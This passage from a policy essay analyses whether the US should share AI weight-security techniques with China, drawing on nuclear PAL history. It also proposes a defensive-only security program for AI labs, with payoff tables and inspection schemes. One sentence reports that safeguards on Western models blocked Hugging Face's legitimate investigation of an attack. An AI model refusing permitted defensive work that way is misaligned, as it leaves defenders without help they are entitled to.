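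The main reason given for thinking protocols are safe to share is that a protocol mostly records what everyone involved already knows. If so, neither side would learn much from it, and the benefit would be that both countries use the same words for the same measures. If a Chinese official knew what an American lab meant by a certain level of security, the official would better understand the lab's announcement that it had reached that level, and might find it less alarming.

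RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts the PAL precedent but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also help make it more capable, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. Most techniques for securing weights carry little of this risk, since keeping a model in a sealed room doesn't improve it. But a long exchange between engineers could help a rival improve its models. An American who explained how to protect a large group of AI chips might have to explain how the lab connects and runs them, just as Chinese visitors to Los Alamos learned how Americans did research.

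Publishing avoids much of this problem. The lab can review a document before releasing it, which it cannot do with a conversation, and American export rules generally exempt published information. But a paper conveys less know-how than a workshop, so publishing works best for the simple techniques that a rival is most likely to figure out anyway.

### How secure weights differ from a locked bomb

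A PAL doesn't make a nuclear weapon more destructive, which is why the United States could give the idea to an enemy. But a lock can change what a state does with its weapons. Kennedy held back weapons shipments to Europe until locks were on the way, so the locks made it easier to deploy American weapons there. A rival that felt safer about its own arsenal might likewise deploy more of it.

Secure weights have a much larger effect of this kind because they let whoever is ahead stay ahead. In the earlier race, winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and a theft sets off a dangerous rush that leaves both at −8. In this example, the United States has secured its labs, so attempts to steal from them succeed 10 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for attempts to steal from China's. The table shows each country's expected payoff if the United States keeps its techniques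 to itself, and if it shares them and China's labs become equally secure.

| Who wins the race | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US 8.2, China −9.8 | US 8.2, China −9.8 |
| China | US −8.4, China −4.4 | US −9.8, China 8.2 |

Sharing doesn't reduce the United States' payoff if it wins. If it loses, sharing reduces its payoff by only 1.4, because it would have gained little from a theft that set off a dangerous rush. That favors sharing, at least for a country confident of its lead. But sharing also raises the difference between China's payoffs from winning and losing from 5.4 to 18, which more than triples its incentive to race. The small reduction in the United States' payoff also depends on the assumption that theft would be a disaster for everyone. If a theft left both countries at zero instead, sharing would reduce the United States' payoff by 7 when it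 lost.

In return, the United States would face less danger from criminals who might steal a Chinese model. This is the strongest similarity to the nuclear cases. But anyone can already download many Chinese models, so at present help would matter only for models that Chinese labs keep private or have not yet released.

Better security at Chinese AI labs would also keep out American intelligence agencies, which are openly interested in those companies. Sharing PALs had no such drawback, because a lock inside a warhead doesn't prevent other countries from counting missiles. An American official who relied on intelligence to judge how close China was to a breakthrough might reasonably prefer that its labs remain poorly secured.

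Contact between experts could replace some of what the spies lost. The United States learned things from the visits to Chinese test sites that it had been unable to learn from a distance, and GAO's account of Russia shows how quickly such knowledge becomes outdated once visits stop. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials similarly argue that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The argument may help persuade Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible at the talks.

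### What the receiver might fear

A rival might refuse help even if the giver meant well. Pakistan's worry about a hidden switch would be even stronger with software, which is easier to tamper with and harder to inspect than a mechanical lock. A Chinese lab that installed an American program to guard its weights would be trusting it with the files American spies most wanted. China also knows about the NSA's break-in at Huawei and the random number generator the agency apparently weakened.

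Bucknall and colleagues raise a related concern that one side might hide a flaw in jointly built verification tools and use it to cheat on an agreement undetected. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. This would help, but a government that feared a very subtle flaw would still want its own experts to build the final version.

The Soviet Union did not have to trust an American lock, because it received the idea and made its own. Sharing ideas instead of products therefore reassures the receiver and protects the giver's secrets. This approach works less well for the complex techniques that Ding says require close contact. A Chinese lab that invited American specialists to improve its defenses would have to show them its weaknesses, and the visits of 1990 would give it reason to doubt that all of them were only engineers. Specialists from a country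 that both sides trusted might be more welcome, if they had the necessary experience.

A rival that is refused help may also get it elsewhere. Hecker found signs that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons science and much less on security. The United States had offered China mostly help with security and much less with weapons science. When that exchange ended in 1999, the United States lost its influence over which subject China learned more about.

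### The talks of 2026

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments began a new round of talks on AI safety, which they had agreed to at a summit in Beijing in May. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that by September they had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that President Trump and President Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington later that month without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for the incident line beforehand.

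The two sides expected to meet again in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in the middle of that month that neither government had said who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning. The publicly announced plans concern incidents and do not mention exchanging methods for protecting weights. Labs or experts acting unofficially may have discussed such methods privately, as nuclear scientists often did before their governments took an interest.

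The incident line could still be a place to start, because both countries would want to know if criminals stole a dangerous model. The country that lost the model would have to admit that its defenses had failed and give some idea of what the model could do. It would also have to decide whether to warn a government that might be the thief. Agreeing in advance on what a warning should contain would make that decision easier, and neither country would have to explain how it guards its labs.

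## A defensive-only security program for an AI lab, worked through

A lab can try to make its own security less alarming without waiting for governments to agree. It could keep every measure that protects its models and publicly give up whatever would help its country dominate a rival. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI labs under the name of non-offensive defense, so this section constructs such a program by applying Møller's definitions to measures like those in the SL5 draft, then tests it against recent work on AI and arms control.

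Two existing proposals come close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state with powerful AI could convince its adversaries that it will show restraint. It relies on costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees", which close off an option instead of only promising not to use it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two assurances states might want. One is that AI will not significantly change the balance of power. The other is that, even if the balance changes, AI will not threaten any state's sovereignty, for instance by undermining its nuclear deterrent. A leading lab that secures its weights helps preserve a lead, so it cannot honestly offer the first assurance and can only try to show that nobody will use the lead to threaten anyone.

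### What to keep and what to leave out

To dominate through AI, a state would need a capable model, people ready to use it against rivals, and a lead that lasted long enough to matter. The "missing link" approach suggests keeping the model and its protection and leaving out as much of the other two as possible. Other military designs suggest further rules.

| Military design | How it limits an attack | Rule for a lab |
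|---|---|---|
| Missing link | The army lacks something an invasion needs | Supply nobody who breaks into foreign networks, and take hands-on security help only from civilian agencies |
| Spider and web | Tanks depend on supplies that stay at home | Run every copy of the model on the lab's own machines, so that the lab can cut off a user who breaks the rules |
| Lower readiness | An attack takes weeks to prepare | Do not spend the time that security gains on faster research |
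| Disengagement, with Møller's warning about crises | Tanks stay away from the border, and nobody moves them suddenly | Switch on SL5 on a date announced in advance |
| Published weapons figures | Neighbors can notice a change | Publish the security standard and every exception to it |

The limit on offensive use would forbid all customers, including the lab's own government, from entering a network without its owner's permission. The lab would lose contracts and official goodwill, and its country would lose some intelligence. Defenders could also suffer if the lab enforced the limit by blocking particular tasks. According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, safeguards on Western commercial models blocked requests from the AI company Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack, so it used a Chinese model with downloadable weights instead. A better rule would exclude organizations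 whose job includes breaking in and leave everyone else free to test their own systems.

Taking help only from civilian agencies would mean weaker tests than the NSA could run, though the lab could still use whatever the NSA publishes. It would also go against the advice in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), which recommends that AI companies work more closely with the national security agencies. The paper estimates that a good team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars to develop one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. A government that did not try this could be surprised by another that did.

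The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 support that worry, but a lab can warn the government of such discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, without hosting the NSA. The rule should depend on what an agency does abroad, not on whether it is civilian. Generous and colleagues, for example, write from Los Alamos, which belongs to a civilian department but designs nuclear weapons.

The promise about research speed would probably be the lab's biggest sacrifice. Suppose a theft would cut its lead over a Chinese rival from twelve months to three. Preventing the theft saves nine months, which the lab would promise to spend on testing, repairs and safety research instead of bringing its next model forward. But if an American competitor is only four months behind, the lab can keep this promise for only four months before the competitor overtakes it. The promise is also vague, because nobody can say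 how fast the lab would otherwise have gone. A limit on the computing power used in its largest training run would be easier to check. People who want secure labs for safety reasons should find the idea acceptable, since they already say that a lead would give labs time to be cautious.

Publishing the security standard has little downside, since the SL5 draft is already public. Publishing the exceptions would be more awkward, but a rival would learn more from them.

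### What a rival could infer

Walls alone say almost nothing about intentions, and a simple calculation shows why. Let p be a rival's starting belief that a state wants only security, a the chance that such a state would take some step, and b the chance that a state seeking dominance would take it. After seeing the step, the rival's belief should be

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If 90 percent of both kinds of state would build strong walls, the ratio is one and the belief does not change. The percentages in the table are invented.

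| What the rival sees | Security-seekers that would do it | Dominance-seekers that would do it | A belief of 0.5 becomes | A belief of 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong walls | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Limits that are costly to fake | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Limits that are cheap to fake | 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Refusal of the costly limits | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A limit is hard to fake if it takes away something that a state seeking dominance particularly wants. Giving up offensive use and accepting a ceiling on training runs both do this. Publishing a security standard does not, because a state seeking dominance could do it as easily as a defensive one. Sharing safety research is also a weak signal. Rendall and colleagues expect it to show a wish to cooperate and avoid a race, but they also point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence.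 A state seeking dominance would therefore also have a reason to share.

*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that any single measure would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. Suppose a lab adopts three measures, each twice as likely to come from a security-seeker as from a dominance-seeker. If the measures are independent, even odds of facing a security-seeker rise to eight to one, a probability of 0.89. If a state willing to fake one measure would fake all three, the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.67. The lab should therefore choose measures that would hurt a deceiver in different ways, such as through lost intelligence, slower research and exposure to lawsuits.

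Beliefs about AI's military potential also matter. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell that potential. He says companies have strong incentives to oversell it because doing so attracts investment. A lab that adopts these limits while calling for a "decisive lead" undermines them.

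### When a rival would hold back too

A rival state may still race even if its opinion of the lab's country improves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and an extreme concentration of power at home, so both states should prefer joint restraint.

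Their example gives each state 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, their table also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. Restraint would then be best whatever the other state did, which contradicts their text. They have probably reversed the two numbers. The corrected payoffs are these:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
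|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint pays when

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which means when q is above 1/9. On these numbers a state should hold back even if it thinks the other will probably race. Katzke and Futerman accordingly conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

But the result depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. A payoff of 0, barely below the 1 for a joint race, seems much too mild for that. If it is −20 instead, restraint pays when

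10q − 20(1 − q) > 2q + (1 − q)

or when q is above 21/29, about 0.72. A state would then need good evidence before it held back.

The limits could persuade a rival to hold back. If security-seekers always hold back and dominance-seekers always race, a rival that sees a 0.5 chance that the lab is a security-seeker will race, but the limits raise that belief to 0.8, which is high enough for restraint. A rival that started below about 0.4 would still race. Security-seekers may also race out of fear. If one in seven does, a belief of 0.8 gives only a 0.69 chance that the lab will hold back, just short of what is needed. One side's program may therefore fail unless the other side also does something to reassure it, much as Møller wanted both sides to be secure at once.

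Katzke and Futerman argue that a public promise is a weak way to raise trust, because a state that breaks it loses little besides credibility. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Verification, by contrast, lets each state see that the other is complying, so a rival would want to check a lab's limits for itself.

### What an inspector could check without learning how to steal

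An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating, but whatever the inspector sees may also help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this problem the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement is possible only if the inspected side can safely reveal enough for an inspector to catch cheating.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, because spies could count those without anyone's permission.

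How much an inspection reveals depends on which other secrets are kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian firms in a country with a free press than at military sites in a closed one. By that standard, an American AI lab looks relatively safe to inspect, but its weights, research methods and customers' conversations may all be on the same network, so an inspector who could look anywhere would learn far more than whether the lab was keeping its promises.

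Strong security can help with this, since the sealed rooms and speed limit in the SL5 draft would make it hard for an inspector to take the weights. Suppose a rival needs openness of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, to catch cheating. A poorly protected lab that could safely allow only 40 would have to refuse, but if better security raised that limit to 70, an agreement would become possible. This is perhaps the best reason for a rival to want an American lab to be secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly observes that monitoring a frontier project would require very high information security. These measures do not protect methods an inspector could memorize, so inspectors should see records and measurements, not code.

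| What the lab says | What an inspector could check | What the inspector would not see | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supplies nobody who breaks into foreign networks | Government contracts and a count of staff on loan | Customers' conversations | A front company or a secret order |
| Only the lab runs its models | A signed tally of authorized copies | Where the copies are and how the network is laid out | A copy that nobody recorded |
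| It has not exceeded its ceiling on training | Electricity use and records made by the chips | Code, data and methods | Progress from better methods |
| Its walls meet the published standard | An auditor's pass or fail on each control | Alarm settings and detailed test results | An attack beyond the auditor's skill |

The chip records could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement true without revealing anything else. Each chip would keep a signed count of its calculations, and the lab would prove that the total for its largest training run was below the ceiling without revealing what it had trained. The rival would have to trust the chips, which would be hard for China when the chips are American. The two sides would need an auditor for the contracts from a country that both trusted.

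Political scientists disagree about how far any of this could work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how the overlap between civilian and military uses of a technology affects arms control. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone", because its military uses look like its civilian ones and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for use. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would not yet be part of the economy and would need enormous data centers that a rival could see from outside.

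Each view seems right about a different part of the program. A ceiling on training limits something large and physical, though it will become less useful as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. The limit on offensive use is in the dead zone, because a request to find flaws looks the same whoever makes it and whatever its purpose. Unfortunately, that limit is also the most directly relevant to China's fears.

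Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognize, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers were putting missiles in hardened silos but still launching space rockets from above ground, so observers could tell them apart. A lab whose government insisted on using its models offensively could likewise confine that use to a separate, declared facility. An inspector could then confirm that the rest of the lab was civilian, although a rival would still have good reason to fear the separate facility.

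### Promises that a lab can take back

A lab could drop most of these rules in a day. Amending a contract is much faster than rebuilding a tank division, so the limits would give a rival less warning than the Soviet withdrawals gave NATO. The lab could promise in its securities filings to give 90 days' notice of any change, which would at least expose it to lawsuits if it changed the rules secretly.

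Keeping the weights on the lab's own machines is a more durable protection than any contract wording. The lab can then withdraw an agency's access if the agency breaks the rules, whereas it cannot be sure of getting back a copy it has handed over. This comes closer to a foreclosure guarantee, though a government could still order the lab to hand over the weights.

Mueller notes that offers to reassure a rival, like threats, have credibility problems, and that they work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. The lab could therefore adopt the limits for a year at a time and renew them if leading Chinese labs published and kept similar ones. This would give the Chinese labs a reason to respond, but it would weaken the signal, because a lab that expected them to refuse could offer the limits without having to keep them for long. It might be better to adopt the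 limit on offensive use unconditionally and make only the ceiling on training depend on what others do. Either way, the lab should not expect quick results. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits their suspicions.

### Whether restraint would invite theft

The deterrence model predicts that an aggressor will see restraint as weakness and try harder to steal. Most of the program gives such an aggressor no new opportunity, because the lab keeps all its defenses. Mueller observes that most measures to protect AI provide little offensive power, so a country can adopt them without making its rivals much less secure. The program also differs from proposals to reassure a rival by leaving data centers open to attack, because the lab gives up only offense.

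Slower research is an exception, because it makes a stolen model valuable for longer. In the earlier speed-limit example, the slow theft took 324 days, long enough for the lab to produce a better model. If the lab slows to one model every 18 months, the stolen copy may still be the best model when the theft is complete. Cutting the speed limit to a third would stretch the theft to 972 days, but it would also slow the lab's legitimate traffic. A lab that promises to slow its research therefore also needs stronger defenses.

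Governments can add the threat of punishment. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses to the theft of weights, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The detailed policy would stay largely classified, and a shorter public version would be deliberately vague. Punishing an actual theft is compatible with non-offensive defense, since a state that does not steal has nothing to fear from it. The vagueness is harder to reconcile with non-offensive defense. China called the American threat of sanctions over distillation "AI hegemonism", and a public policy that left the offense undefined would invite the same reply. A safer policy would define exactly what counts as theft and leave only the size of the response uncertain.

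Punishment also works poorly against a thief who expects to stay hidden, which is a familiar problem in deterring cyberattacks. Mueller thinks better ways to identify attackers would be plainly desirable, because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone who has not attacked. They would also protect China from an accusation based on a guess. But the best evidence about an attacker may come from inside a foreign network, so a defensive program should start with evidence from the lab's own systems.

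### A government that the lab cannot bind

A government can work around one lab's refusal by turning to its competitors, as with Mythos. This weakens the signal more than the risk of the lab changing its mind does, because a government seeking dominance loses little by tolerating the refusal. Perhaps 60 percent of such governments would tolerate it, compared with the 20 percent that would accept a limit on every lab. The rival's belief that the government is not seeking dominance would then rise only from 0.5 to 0.57, and the rival would be right not to relax.

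A single lab can still make its security look less like part of a spy agency, which may spare it some suspicion and attempts at infiltration. Changing a rival's beliefs about the whole country would require all the leading labs to adopt the limits, and a law or presidential order to keep the government from getting around them. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, and they expect companies to join so they can keep access to government customers and other valuable markets. Such a group would more readily accept standards that separated military from civilian AI than a ban on offensive use, because governments would keep their military systems.

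*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies develop frontier AI together. The government would be a party to the rules instead of an outsider who could override them, and monitoring could assure rivals that there were no secret data centers or training runs. But the partnership would continue to keep the most advanced chips from China, which the Chinese government already calls economic coercion, and Chinese inspectors would be checking a project that their country probably could not join.
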